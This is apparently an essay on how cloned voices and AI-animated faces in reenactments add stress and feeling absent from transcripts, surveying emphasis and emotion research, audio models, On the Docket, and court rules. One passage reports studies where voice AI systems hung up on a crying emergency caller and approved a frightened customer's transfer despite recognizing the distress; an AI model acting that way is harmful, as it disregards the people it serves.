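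The advertisement left out Schumer's explanation, which viewers need in order to understand the line. This omission is a better test than coverage, because a single quotation can never cover an interview. Under the Masson rule, the NRSC could argue that the quotation kept the gist, since Schumer did think the shutdown was helping Democrats. His lawyers could answer that the video makes him seem callous in a way the interview does not, and the Court recognized that a quotation can do harm by suggesting an attitude the speaker does not hold. Finding out whether the advertisement leads people to think he was pleased that others were suffering would require comparing its viewers with readers of the interview.

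By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project had counted more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material in that election cycle, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). One of them, also from the NRSC, joined old social-media posts by James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, into a single "dramatic reading". According to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), the generated Talarico reads a post about "radicalised white men" and adds "So true" while another voice whispers "white men". A claim check would flag "So true", because Talarico's posts contain no such comment. It would miss the whisper, which only repeats his words, and how the advertisement joins posts from different years into one apparently gleeful performance.

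## Emphasis added by the voice

The whisper in the Talarico advertisement changed the message without changing any of the words. A voice clone can do the same, even by accident, by stressing one word of a sentence, and neither a claim check nor a re-transcription check will detect the change.

The first sentence of the brakes testimony has eight words, and moving the stress along it produces almost as many messages:

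| Stressed word | What a listener may conclude |
|---|---|
| *I* | Somebody else told him, perhaps the garage |
| *never* | She is firmly denying an accusation |
| *told* | She let him believe it, or hinted at it |
| *him* | She told another person |
| *the* | Very little, because the reading is so odd |
| *brakes* | She told him that some other part was safe |
| *were* | She told him they would be safe, or ought to be |
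| *safe* | She told him something else about them, such as that they were new |

These differences matter in a lawsuit because a witness who stresses *told* comes close to admitting that she misled the driver, while one who stresses *I* suggests that someone else did.

Listeners draw conclusions from which word a speaker stresses, and mostly the same ones. For *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) had an actor record sentences with the stress in different places. For example, "I didn't take your *book*" implies the speaker took something else. Three people heard 100 of the recordings and chose between two possible meanings for each. They picked the intended one 92.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Real testimony is probably less clear, because the study used only sentences that allow two readings and the actor was trying to convey one of them. Stress also doesn't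 always imply a contrast. *StressTest* describes stress that intensifies a word ("They *loved* how you treated her dog") and stress that marks surprising news.

### When stress changes whether a sentence is true

The linguist Mats Rooth explained the contrasts by proposing that stress calls up alternatives. Cohen (1999), in *How are Alternatives Computed?*, sets out the theory. Every phrase has its ordinary meaning and also a second one, which is the set of meanings that result from replacing the stressed part with other things of the same type. If the witness stresses *him*, the set is:

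{I never told x the brakes were safe | x is a person}

Context narrows the set of alternatives to the relevant people, such as the driver, her sister and the mechanic. A listener may then wonder why she singled out the driver, and the obvious explanation is that she did tell one of the others. Cohen disagrees with Rooth about how to work out the set for complex sentences, and derives it from what a sentence presupposes, but both hold that stress brings alternatives to mind.

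The witness could cancel that implication by adding "or anyone else". But in a sentence with "only", moving the stress can make a true sentence false. Rooth's example is "I only introduced Bill to Sue", said by someone who introduced Bill and Tom to Sue and made no other introductions. If the speaker stresses *Bill*, the sentence is false, because they also introduced Tom to Sue. If the speaker stresses *Sue*, it is true, because they introduced Bill to nobody else.

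Suppose the witness also testified, "I only told the garage about the squeal." She had told the garage about the squeal and a soft brake pedal, and had told nobody else about either. Her sentence is true with the stress on *garage*, but with the stress on *squeal* it means she told the garage about nothing else, which is false. A clone that stresses *squeal* would therefore add a false claim to her testimony, even though its words match the transcript exactly.

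"Always" and "usually" work the same way. Suppose Mary goes to the movies with many people, but John never goes without her. Then "Mary always takes John to the movies" is true with the stress on *Mary* and false with the stress on *John*. A checker can search a script for these words and listen to those lines first.

### Measuring how much a word stands out

Speakers emphasize a word mainly by raising its pitch, lengthening it and saying it more loudly. Raw measurements are of little use for detecting emphasis, because "brakes" takes longer to say than "him" in any reading and pitch tends to drift down over a sentence. *EME-TTS* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a word's average pitch and length with the averages for the whole sentence.

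It is better still to compare the word with itself. Cassini, Hain and Ragni (2025), in *Emphasis Sensitivity in Speech Representations*, point out that a word sounds prominent only relative to how it would sound without emphasis and to the speech around it. They measure the change in length as:

δ = (length with emphasis − length without) / length without

If "him" lasts 0.20 seconds in a plain reading and 0.29 seconds in the clone's, δ is 0.45. For comparison, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small listening test in *EmpDPO* to find settings that would make one speech generator stress an English word clearly but naturally. They chose to make the word 45% longer, 4 decibels louder than the speaker's average and 4.5 semitones higher, which would raise a 200-hertz voice to about 260 hertz.

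A checker that only flags words crossing such thresholds can miss emphasis. According to research summarized in *Tracing the Phonetic Space of Prosodic Focus Marking*, even small rises in pitch can greatly affect how prominent a word sounds. Speakers can also emphasize a word by flattening what follows it, which measurements of the word alone would miss.

Trained detectors learn the patterns from examples instead. *EmphAssess* (de Seyssel, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called EmphaClass, which classifies every 20-millisecond slice of speech as emphasized or not and counts a word as emphasized if more than half of its slices are. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect detector, was 93.5% on synthetic speech and 78.4% on recordings of real people, some of them whispering or laughing.

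Those scores depend on people's judgments of which words are emphasized, and people often disagree. *Crowdsourced and Automatic Speech Prominence Estimation* (Morrison, Pawar and colleagues, 2023) defines a word's prominence as the degree to which an average native listener perceives it as standing out, so an individual listener can be wrong about it. On the usual agreement scale, where 1 is perfect, its annotators reached only 0.23 when marking words in audiobooks. The highest figure comes from *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (Wei, Aneja and colleagues, 2026), whose listeners marked words in acted speech and reached 0.45 overall, ranging from 0.29 for Chinese to 0.52 for Brazilian Portuguese. When de Seyssel and colleagues asked expert annotators to mark synthetic English sentences, 86% of the words they marked were ones the voice was meant to stress,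 but they found only half of the words it was meant to stress.

One colleague's judgment about whether the clone stressed *him* is weak evidence either way. Wei and colleagues had ten people mark the emphasized words in each clip, and counted a word as emphasized if more than half had marked it. They also required everyone to mark at least one word per clip. A film-maker should drop that rule, because "nothing stood out" is a useful answer.

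### When a recording of the person exists

A film-maker who has the witness on tape may still need a voice clone if the tape is too noisy to broadcast or the film needs her testimony in Spanish. A checker can then compare the clone's stresses with those on the tape, word by word.

EmphAssess measures how well generated speech preserves the emphasis of the original. Software transcribes the generated speech and finds where each word begins and ends, and a detector marks the emphasized words. An alignment program then matches each word of the output to its counterpart in the original, even if the output is a paraphrase or a translation. Precision is the share of emphasized words in the output that are also emphasized in the original, and recall is the share of emphasized words in the original that are still emphasized in the output.

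Suppose the witness stressed *never* and *checked* on the tape, and the clone stresses *never* and *him*. Precision and recall are both 50%, but the film-maker needs to know which words differ. The added stress on *him* suggests there was a second listener. The missing stress on *checked* is probably a smaller fault here, though losing the stress on *never* would weaken her denial.

When de Seyssel and colleagues compared their English test sentences with themselves, the F1 score was 89%, so some of the errors come from the checking software. The ceiling for Spanish translations was only 58%, which means a Spanish dub could put every stress in the right place and still score badly. The researchers advise against using their detector outside their own benchmark. The detector also treats emphasis as present or absent, so a clone that turned the witness's mild stress on *never* into a shout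 would pass.

People can make the same comparison without the software. Ten listeners mark the stressed words on the tape, and ten others mark them in the clone. Suppose two of the first group and eight of the second mark *him*. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. The testimony has 14 words, and any of them could show a gap by chance, so the film-maker should repeat the test with new listeners on any word that does.

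### When only the text exists

With a typed transcript, a checker can judge only whether the context supports the clone's stresses. Under Rooth's theory, this means checking whether the record contains one of the alternatives that a stress brings to mind. A stress on *him* would fit if the lawyer had just asked what the witness told her sister. If the transcript mentions no one else she might have told, the stress suggests a conversation for which there is no evidence.

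*Knowing What to Stress* (Turetzky, Dekel et al., 2026) tests whether speech generators can work out the right stress for themselves. Its benchmark, CAST, has 113 sentences, each with two contexts that call for different stresses. For example, in "She published the essay in the winter issue," the speaker should stress *winter* if someone has just said that the essay ran in the spring, but *published* if someone has just said that they thought she sent a draft. A generator that always stresses the same word will be right in one context by luck, so the strictest score requires it to stress the right word, and not the other candidate, in both.

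The researchers gave the same items to language models, which only had to name the word:

| System | Right word stressed or named | Right in both contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, naming the word | 88.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-TTS, speaking without the context | 42.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-TTS, speaking with the context as an instruction | 38.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o mini's voice, with the context as an instruction | 35.4% | 3.5% |
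| GPT-4o mini's voice, told which word to stress | 51.8% | 11.5% |

Giving a voice generator the context made no clear difference for any of the systems tested. Telling it which word to stress helped, but it still got the stress wrong about half the time.

These figures probably understate how well the generators performed. An automatic detector called WhiStress judged which words they had stressed, and its agreement with a panel of three listeners was only 0.32 on the agreement scale. The listeners agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.36. A generator is scored as right in both contexts only if the detector is right several times in a row, so even a perfect generator would have scored well below 100%. Detector noise doesn't explain why the context failed to help, though, because the same detector registered an improvement when the researchers specified which word to stress.

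Language models also wrote the sentences and the intended answers. Turetzky and colleagues therefore had three people choose the stressed word in 50 of the items, and each matched the benchmark's answer 80% to 94% of the time. Any two of them agreed on about 79% of items, even though the sentences were written to have one right answer. The context of a real deposition will often leave the choice more open. Even when the context points to one word, it shows only that stress there would make sense. The witness may have stressed another word, because witnesses sometimes stress words that nobody would have predicted.

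Generators have become better at stressing a given word since the systems in CAST, but the results are uneven. *EmphTTS* reports F1 scores from 0.26 to 0.63 for four leading open systems on sentences with marked stresses. The paper's new system reached 0.75 but got 3.25% of words wrong, while none of the four exceeded 0.5%. For a reenactment, the better stress isn't worth the extra wrong words unless someone checks every word. The detector used for scoring gave the benchmark's own reference speech only 0.60, so it is a rough guide at best.

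The film-maker also has to check for stresses that nobody asked for. In Chen and colleagues' listening test, 364 native speakers of six languages heard generated sentences with one word highlighted on the screen, rated how strongly the voice emphasized it, and said whether any other word sounded emphasized. When the generator had no instructions about stress, they reported another emphasized word 42% of the time. With the intended word marked, the figure was 32% for the researchers' best version and 29% for Fish Audio S2, a public system. Some of those stresses may have been harmless, and the question may have prompted people to find one. Still, at 32%, one person listening to a 60-line script would report a stray stress in about 19 lines. Naturalness ratings would not reveal them, since the marked and unmarked versions scored almost the same (3.47 and 3.45 out of five).

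It is sensible to leave most lines with the default English pattern, which puts the main stress late in the sentence, on "safe" in the testimony's first line. Yosha and colleagues describe a school of linguistics that treats this pattern as a product of grammar, not meaning. The pattern isn't perfectly neutral, for the reasons given earlier about delivery in general, and if the clone overdoes the stress, listeners will start to wonder what the witness did say about the brakes. Where the lawyer's question calls for a particular stress, a language model can suggest the word and a person can approve it.

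Language models can also help after the clone has spoken. Yosha and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of each StressTest recording with the stressed words marked, and it chose the intended meaning 86.2% of the time. The version of GPT-4o that took the audio directly was right 68.8% of the time. Both models are old now, and newer ones may well do better with audio, but the two-step method also lets the film-maker see which words the detector marked and correct any mistakes before asking what the stress implies.

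### Other languages and emotional speech

Most detectors were trained on calm English speech, but testimony is often neither calm nor in English. Wei and colleagues tested EmphaClass and WhiStress on 10,000 acted recordings in seven languages and 34 emotions and styles. Detectors trained on one language worked nearly as well on a closely related one, as with Spanish and Italian, but much worse between European languages and Chinese, where pitch also distinguishes words. Training on all the languages together largely fixed this, though results remained weakest for Chinese.

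Differences in emotion between training and test speech lowered accuracy less. In low-energy speech (sadness, shame, calm and so on), EmphaClass marked 87.1% of words correctly when trained on such speech and 85.7% when trained only on high-energy emotions such as anger and fear. For WhiStress the figures were 91.2% and 90.8%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. Listeners marked only 15% to 22% of words as emphasized, so a program that never marked any word would be right 78% to 85% of the time. The original EmphaClass, trained before this study, scored 79.8% on the English recordings, which may be no better than marking nothing. WhiStress scored 88.1%. The retrained detectors' graded scores are more convincing. In the tests on emotion, they followed the average listener's closely, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.85.

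The recordings are also performances by voice actors. Someone who breaks down on the witness stand may stress words less tidily than an actor would, and listeners have trouble hearing which words are stressed in some emotional speech. When Li and colleagues asked 11 people to identify the stressed words in generated speech, the listeners were right 77% of the time for neutral sentences and 55% for surprised ones, because surprise raises the pitch at the end and makes the last word sound stressed. A change to the system raised these figures to 80% and 64%. Added stress also made neutral speech more likely to sound emotional.

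### So Ordered and the disclaimer

A producer who can't establish the right emphasis might tell listeners to ignore the emphasis they hear. *So Ordered* (2026) is a podcast of AI readings of the US Supreme Court's majority opinions, each in a synthetic voice styled "to loosely resemble" the justice who wrote it. Its description says that the model produces the tone, inflection, pacing and emphasis, which "should not be attributed to any individual."

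This statement is accurate, and more candid about delivery than most reenactments are. The stresses are not the justices', and for most of an opinion no recording exists that could supply them. On the Docket avoids the problem by using the Court's own recordings, in which the emphasis is the justices' own. So Ordered generally can't do this because it reads the published text, which justices usually only summarize when they announce a decision from the bench.

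The notice is a less satisfactory solution because listeners must separate the emphasis from the justice while the voice leads them to connect the two. A plain narrator's voice would have made that separation clear without a notice, and little would have been lost, since the podcast exists to convey the text.

It is uncertain whether listeners can follow the instruction. Some evidence suggests that people discount cues from a speaker they find unreliable. In *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, participants inferred fewer contrasts from adjectives when they were told the speaker had a language impairment and heard the speaker use adjectives unhelpfully. They did the same when they only heard the unhelpful adjectives, so experience of the speaker was enough. The study doesn't show that a warning alone would work, and listeners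 have no reason to doubt a fluent synthetic voice.

There is also evidence that stress affects what listeners remember. According to *Mapping Pitch Accents to Memory Representations in Spoken Discourse Among Chinese Learners*, native English speakers who hear a contrastive stress are better at rejecting the specific alternative it contrasts with in a later memory test, which suggests that they stored that alternative along with the sentence. Learners of English did not get the same benefit. A native speaker might therefore remember the contrast long after forgetting the disclaimer. This is a guess, because the experiments did not test a synthetic voice with a disclaimer.

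Even a listener who follows the instruction perfectly will have trouble interpreting "only". Suppose an opinion contains the sentence "The Act only requires the agency to notify the owner." Stressing *notify* implies that the agency need not get the owner's consent, while stressing *owner* implies that it need not tell the neighbours. Knowing that a model added the stress doesn't help the listener decide what the Court held, and someone listening on a train is unlikely to look it up.

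The notice is also too broad. Justices sometimes italicize a word, and then the emphasis is part of the record. A good reading would stress that word, but under the notice, listeners should disregard that stress too. The producers could mark the italics for the voice, check that it stresses them, and say that they have done so. They should also list the "light adaptations" they make to the text, since a notice about tone doesn't cover changes to the words.

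The producers could test the notice by recording the sentence about the Act twice, once with each stress. They would play each recording to two groups, only one of which hears the notice first, and ask all four groups what the Act requires. If the answers still depend on the stress among people who heard the notice, the voice is adding an inference despite the notice.

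## Feeling added by voice and face

Affect is the feeling that a voice or face conveys. It usually extends over a whole sentence or more, and listeners use it to judge the speaker's state of mind. Emphasis falls on particular words and shows listeners what the speaker is contrasting. A voice clone could therefore stress the right word in every line of the brakes testimony and still add feeling by sobbing throughout.

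Feeling shown by voice or face also differs from feeling that the speaker puts into words. The transcript supports the regret stated in "I wish I had checked them", but not the grief that a sob would add.

### Named emotions and scales

Listeners can label the feeling in a voice by choosing from a list of named emotions or by rating the voice on scales. MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast clips, has both kinds of label. According to *MATER* (2025), the list contains anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. The seven-point scales cover valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong).

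Suppose the film-maker has four readings of "I wish I had checked them". Listeners might score them like this:

| Delivery | Named emotion | Pleasantness (1–7) | Arousal (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Neutral | 4 | 3 |
| Slow and quiet | Sadness | 2 | 2 |
| Sobbing | Sadness | 1 | 6 |
| Sharp and annoyed | Anger | 2 | 6 |

The names don't separate the quiet reading from the sobbing one, although a sob suggests much stronger feeling. The scales do, but they give the sobbing and annoyed readings nearly the same scores, even though the sob suggests that she blames herself and the annoyance suggests that she is tired of the question. A checker should therefore collect both names and scale scores. Neither covers guilt or remorse, so the film-maker also has to ask about them directly.

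### How well people agree

Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, studied 6,902 clips of acted Italian speech in seven emotions, each judged by five listeners. Individual listeners picked the acted emotion 66% of the time, and the most popular choice among the five matched it 79% of the time. Listener agreement was 0.48 on the usual agreement scale. Listeners most often confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness.

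Even when the same person judged the same clip twice for CREMA-D, another standard collection, the two answers matched only about 70% of the time, according to *Style Amnesia* (2025). One colleague's opinion is therefore weak evidence, as it is for emphasis.

How much people agree about emotion depends heavily on the question they are asked. On one widely used collection, *Beyond Text* (2026) reports agreement of 0.28 for named emotions, 0.30 for arousal and 0.68 for pleasantness. *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports agreement of 0.86 among three people who chose only between calm, angry and panic. Asking whether the witness sounds calm, upset or distraught would probably give more consistent answers than a list of eight emotions, but would miss finer differences.

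Listeners often disagree about the emotion in natural speech too. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) scores the spread of listeners' votes on 267,905 MSP-Podcast clips from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the votes are evenly divided among all the emotions. Between 20% and 34% of the clips scored above 0.6, depending on the part of the collection.

### Automatic emotion recognizers

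The recognizers Giordano and colleagues tested have two parts. A large network, already trained on general speech, turns each short slice of audio into 1,024 numbers. A much smaller network, trained on clips that people labelled, averages those numbers over the clip and gives a probability for each emotion.

The choice of labels determines what the recognizer predicts. The best version trained on the emotions the speakers were acting got 82.5% right, averaged over the seven emotions, while the best version trained on the listeners' most popular choice got 74.6%. These scores measure different things, and a reenactment check needs the listeners' labels because it concerns what audiences hear.

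Training on the full spread of votes suits a reenactment even better. If three of five listeners hear sadness and two hear no particular emotion, the recognizer learns to output 60% sadness and 40% neutral. Training this way brought its probabilities closer to the listeners' votes, especially on ambiguous clips, though it picked the most popular emotion about as often as before. Recognizers trained on the most popular choice matched it on 92% of clips where the listeners were unanimous but only 48% of clips where the vote was tied.

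Published accuracy figures for speech emotion recognition can hide disagreement among listeners. According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025), a 2025 competition left clips out of its test when listeners could not agree on one emotion. A film-maker can't leave out lines of testimony for that reason, so the published figures may not apply to a reenactment.

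Running several speech emotion recognizers may not catch many more mistakes than running one. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tested three on 65 samples of real conversation. All three were right on 35 samples and all three were wrong on 24, so comparing their answers would seldom have exposed a mistake.

Many recognizers also use the transcript, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) explains. That can improve accuracy on ordinary speech, but it is a drawback here. A recognizer that detects sadness in the words "I wish I had checked them" might report it whether the clone sobs or speaks flatly.

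### Do audio language models judge the voice or the words?

An audio language model accepts a recording and a written question, so the film-maker could simply ask one whether the witness sounds grief-stricken. Such a model may also answer from the words. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured this by giving models either an original recording or a plain synthetic reading of the same words:

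recording gain = accuracy with the recording − accuracy with the synthetic reading

On questions about a whole recording, such as the speaker's identity or emotion, the real recording improved the accuracy of 19 open models by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 27.7 points and answered 75% of those questions correctly, compared with 47% for the open models.

The open models often pick up tone of voice but fail to use it when describing a recording. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, whispering and laughing. A simple classifier could identify the style from the models' internal representations 82% to 85% of the time, but the models' descriptions of the tone were right only 20% to 54% of the time. One model described "Go to hell!" as angry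 in all seven styles. The best model recognized 94% of whispers but only 30% of sad readings.

AI systems seem to be generally weak at handling quiet feelings. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 voice agents on calls where the words stayed the same but the sound changed the right response. When the four leading systems recognized the caller's feeling, they still acted on the words alone in 52% of cases of quiet states such as resignation or confusion, compared with 6% for acute alarm such as panic. The feelings in a deposition are more likely to be quiet. Mangla also had a Gemini model judge whether clips conveyed the intended cue, and it agreed with people on only a third of 61 clips.

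A reenactment check also needs a judge that can report when two readings don't differ. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two recordings better fitted a description such as "whispering", and allowed them to call a tie. When the two fitted equally well, people called a tie 85% of the time, compared with 18% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4% for GPT-4o's audio version. These models are now old, but a checker should test any newer model on pairs that people can't tell apart before trusting it to find a difference.

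Jeon and colleagues also report that Gemini's accuracy on speaking style fell from 84% to 37% when the two recordings had different words, which they attribute to reliance on the text. That probably explains only a small part of the drop. The published figures fit almost exactly if all the tied pairs had different words, in which case accuracy on the untied pairs fell only from 84% to about 74%. Giving a model two readings of the same line is still sensible, and a film-maker would have those anyway.

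Asking a model which reading is better is a poor way to check for added feeling. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, found that emotional delivery changed AI judges' ratings of speech quality, and that the judges' written explanations rarely named the sound that had changed the rating. A film-maker who chose the highest-rated version could therefore add feeling without any warning from the judge.

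### Matched clips and blind listeners

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They used a speech generator to make three pairs of clips, each with the same words spoken in two ways. A caller told an emergency dispatcher that everything was fine, calmly or while crying. A bank customer approved a transfer in a calm or a frightened voice, and a volunteer agreed to help sincerely or sarcastically.

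When the systems had to act on these calls, all four ended the call with the crying caller in all five attempts. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 attempts and signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time. Yet when Bartelds and colleagues asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems usually recognized the feeling. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus identified it in 20 of 20 attempts for each marked clip and never reported it in the neutral ones. Its smaller version called both the calm and the frightened customer frightened every time.

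Telling the systems to pay attention to the voice helped only with the bank transfer. They still ended the call in 19 of 20 attempts when told not to end it based on the words alone if the caller sounded distressed.

The study's controls are more useful for checking a reenactment than its results. Bartelds and colleagues had five people listen to the clips without knowing which feeling each was meant to convey. The listeners heard the intended feeling in all 15 judgments of the marked clips, but also in 4 of 15 judgments of the neutral clips. The neutral clips therefore showed that some people hear distress, fear or sarcasm in an ordinary voice. The researchers also gave the words alone to a language model, which never inferred distress or fear but inferred sarcasm in 5 of 20 attempts.

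The film-maker can copy this design, with people in place of the language model. Suppose three groups of 20 answer the question "Was the witness grief-stricken?" after getting the same line in different forms:

| What the group gets | "Yes" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The transcript | 4 |
| An even reading in the cloned voice | 6 |
| The film's reading | 15 |

The film's reading produces 15 "yes" answers, 11 more than the transcript and nine more than an even reading by the clone. A gap of nine between two groups of 20 would arise by chance only about one time in 100, so the film-maker should record the line again. If the even reading had also produced 15, changing the delivery would not have solved the problem.

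Bartelds and colleagues also separated what a system detects from what it does, and the film-maker should separate what viewers notice about the witness from how they judge her. A viewer may blame her less because of a catch in her voice, even if they wouldn't describe her as grief-stricken. The film-maker should ask another set of viewers and readers how responsible she was for the crash, without mentioning her voice.

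This test can't show how the witness felt, because the film-maker has only her words, whereas Bartelds and colleagues knew which feeling each clip was supposed to convey. Where a tape exists, listeners can compare the clone with it. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for speech translation, gives a suitable procedure. Listeners ignore the words, sum up the emotion of each clip in one word, then compare the type of emotion, its intensity and the speaker's subtle attitude. They give five points if all three match and four if only the intensity or some detail differs slightly.

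### What a generated face adds to real audio

A genuine recording settles the words, the stress and the feeling in the voice, but a face needs much more. In Totenberg (2026), in *An AI project is creating videos*, NPR plays part of the US Supreme Court's 2024 session on presidential immunity. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, says the new immunity "now lies about like a loaded weapon" for any president who puts personal interests above the nation's. There is no film of her saying it, so anyone animating her has to make choices such as these:

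| Feature | Possible choices | What a viewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Down at her papers, or across at the Chief Justice | She is reading a prepared text, or accusing a colleague |
| Brow | Smooth or drawn together | She is composed, or angry |
| Mouth between sentences | Relaxed or tight | She is at ease, or holding something back |
| Posture | Sitting back or leaning forward | She is resigned, or still trying to persuade |
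| Setting | A close-up, or the whole bench | She stands alone, or her colleagues are listening |

The audio rules out some facial movements, since the lips have to match the sounds and a broad grin would clash with her voice. But it doesn't show where she looked. A glance at Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, could turn a criticism of a ruling into a personal rebuke, and comparing the soundtrack with the recording would show no difference.

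### On the Docket

On the Docket makes videos of this kind from unaltered National Archives recordings, including that session. Michigan Public's *AI brings Supreme Court decisions to life* (2026) describes Roberts's 14-minute summary followed by Sotomayor's dissent, 38 minutes in all. The political scientists Jerry Goldman, who founded the Oyez archive of Supreme Court recordings, and Timothy Johnson lead the project. They want the public to see announcements that only people in the courtroom can watch because the Court bans cameras. The Court also doesn't release the audio until months later.

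The team took the justices' mannerisms, head tilts and hand gestures from photographs and videos of their public appearances. In early attempts, justices vanished from the bench or all leaned forward together. In *With AI, Supreme Court is seen as well as heard* (Brown, 2026), Johnson says the team was very careful not to make the justices look irritated or in agreement, because the modellers had not been in the courtroom.

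That is a good reason for restraint, which excludes the most damaging additions, but a restrained face can also mislead. Michigan Public calls the two justices' words "passionate", and a composed face under a passionate voice may suggest self-control that Sotomayor did not show. The gestures are also taken from speeches, and she may well move differently in front of an audience that came to hear her than when telling her colleagues they are wrong.

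On the Docket has since added three oral arguments from April 2026, which raise a harder problem because most of the justices are listening at any moment. The recording contains no information about a silent justice's face, so a nod or a frown while a lawyer talks would be invented. Keeping listeners out of the shot, or nearly still, would avoid this.

The makers label the pictures as AI-generated and deliberately gave them a slightly cartoonish look. Johnson said this would make the boundary between authentic audio and generated video "incredibly stark". He said more realistic versions were easy to make and the team was still debating whether to use them. Using them would be a mistake, because the cartoonish look reminds viewers throughout the video that the face is artificial, while a label is easy to miss.

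The project's own descriptions are less careful. On the Docket's stated goal is an accurate, "deeptruth" visualization, but without footage nobody can tell whether a justice's expression is accurate. In the University of Minnesota's *On the Docket converts Supreme Court audio into AI-generated visuals*, the founder of the project's design firm says the aim was to make people feel they are sitting in the Court's chamber. The better the design does this, the more likely viewers are to forget that they haven't seen the justices.

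Johnson says the response from the legal community has been overwhelmingly positive, while some social media feedback has been negative, partly because of the animated look. The Court had not commented by February 2026. In *"On The Docket" Brings SCOTUS Opinion Announcements to Life Using AI*, Manny Marotta of Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for openness at the Court, praises the wider access, the genuine audio and the labels, but finds the avatars eerie and compares the experience to a video game. He also argues that body language "communicates real meaning in a courtroom" and that audiences deserve authentic gestures.

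Marotta's point about body language is the strongest objection to the videos, because viewers who treat gestures as meaningful will also interpret generated ones. To find out how much this matters, the makers could play the dissent to three groups, one with audio alone, one with a still photograph and one with the generated video, and ask each group how angry Sotomayor was with her colleagues. If only the video changes the answers, the photograph would be the safer choice, though it might reach fewer of the young viewers the project wants, who Johnson says are much more likely to watch a video than to listen to a recording.

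### Would a flat delivery solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to remove the feeling by using an even voice and a nearly still face, and some evidence supports this. In Giordano and colleagues' study, listeners recognized neutral speech more reliably than any acted emotion, and their most popular choice matched the speaker's instructions on 92% of neutral clips. Huo and colleagues played 15 people matched recordings of the same sentences, and the listeners preferred the neutral reading to the sad one by a wide margin and to the happy one by a smaller margin.

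Listeners may judge a speaker less favorably for a flat voice. *Justice at Risk* summarizes experiments in which defendants who showed little emotion in their face or voice seemed less credible than highly emotional ones, though only when the evidence was weak. Viewers of a short film usually see little of the evidence, so a flat voice may affect their judgment in much the same way. A later experiment found that sad or despairing defendants seemed more credible than lighthearted ones.

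People also punish an apparent lack of remorse. In *Effective connectivity and criminal sentencing decisions*, ordinary people and legal experts set sentences in five hypothetical murder cases. Every participant gave a remorseless defendant a heavier sentence than the original one and a remorseful defendant a lighter one. The participants did not judge cloned voices, so the experiment doesn't show that an even reading sounds remorseless. But it suggests that viewers could judge the witness more harshly if they hear the even "I wish I had checked them" as cold.

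A still face can also look fake. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, by Heaton, Cleary and Navin, describes a California judge who became suspicious of a witness video partly because the face barely moved. The plaintiffs had submitted the video as real testimony, but it was a deepfake. Looking artificial may be an advantage in an openly labelled reenactment, but viewers can still find the witness cold.

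The film-maker should therefore treat the flat version as one candidate and test it like the others. Suppose people who read the transcript rate the witness's remorse at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and separate groups rate three readings:

| Reading | Average remorse (1–7) | Difference from the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.4 | −1.5 |
| Slightly subdued | 4.7 | −0.2 |
| Sobbing | 6.5 | +1.6 |

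The flat reading understates her remorse almost as much as the sobbing one overstates it. The subdued reading is the best of the three because it comes closest to the transcript, although the witness may have sounded nothing like it. If every reading changed the rating a lot, the film-maker could show the line as text on the screen, without a voice or a face.

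## What courts have required of reenactments

Courts have long allowed trial lawyers to present an absent person's words to a jury, and their rules from before voice cloning already deal with many of the additions a voice clone can make.

### Reading a deposition aloud

If a witness who has given a deposition dies, falls ill or moves too far away to attend the trial, a lawyer can have the transcript read to the jury. Usually one person reads the questions while another, often a colleague of the lawyer's, sits in the witness box and reads the answers.

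If the brakes witness died before trial and a lawyer offered only part of her deposition, the other side could require the lawyer to add any other part that the jury ought in fairness to consider with it, under Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern lawsuits in US federal courts. A lawyer who offered "I wish I had checked them" might have to add "I doubt it would have made any difference." The same rule lets either side insist that jurors see or hear a recording of the deposition, if one exists, unless the judge finds good cause to have the transcript read instead. Rule 30 forbids recording techniques that distort a witness's "appearance or demeanor".

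No federal rule governs how a person reading testimony aloud should sound. Judges can use their general power over how lawyers present evidence to stop a reader who sobs, sneers or pauses for effect. The model civil instructions for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, include an optional sentence telling jurors to place no significance on the reader's "behavior or tone of voice". Jurors can easily understand this instruction because they can see that the reader is not the witness. If a voice clone read the answers, the judge could give the same instruction, but jurors would be hearing what seemed to be the witness's own tone.

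### Commonwealth v. Serge

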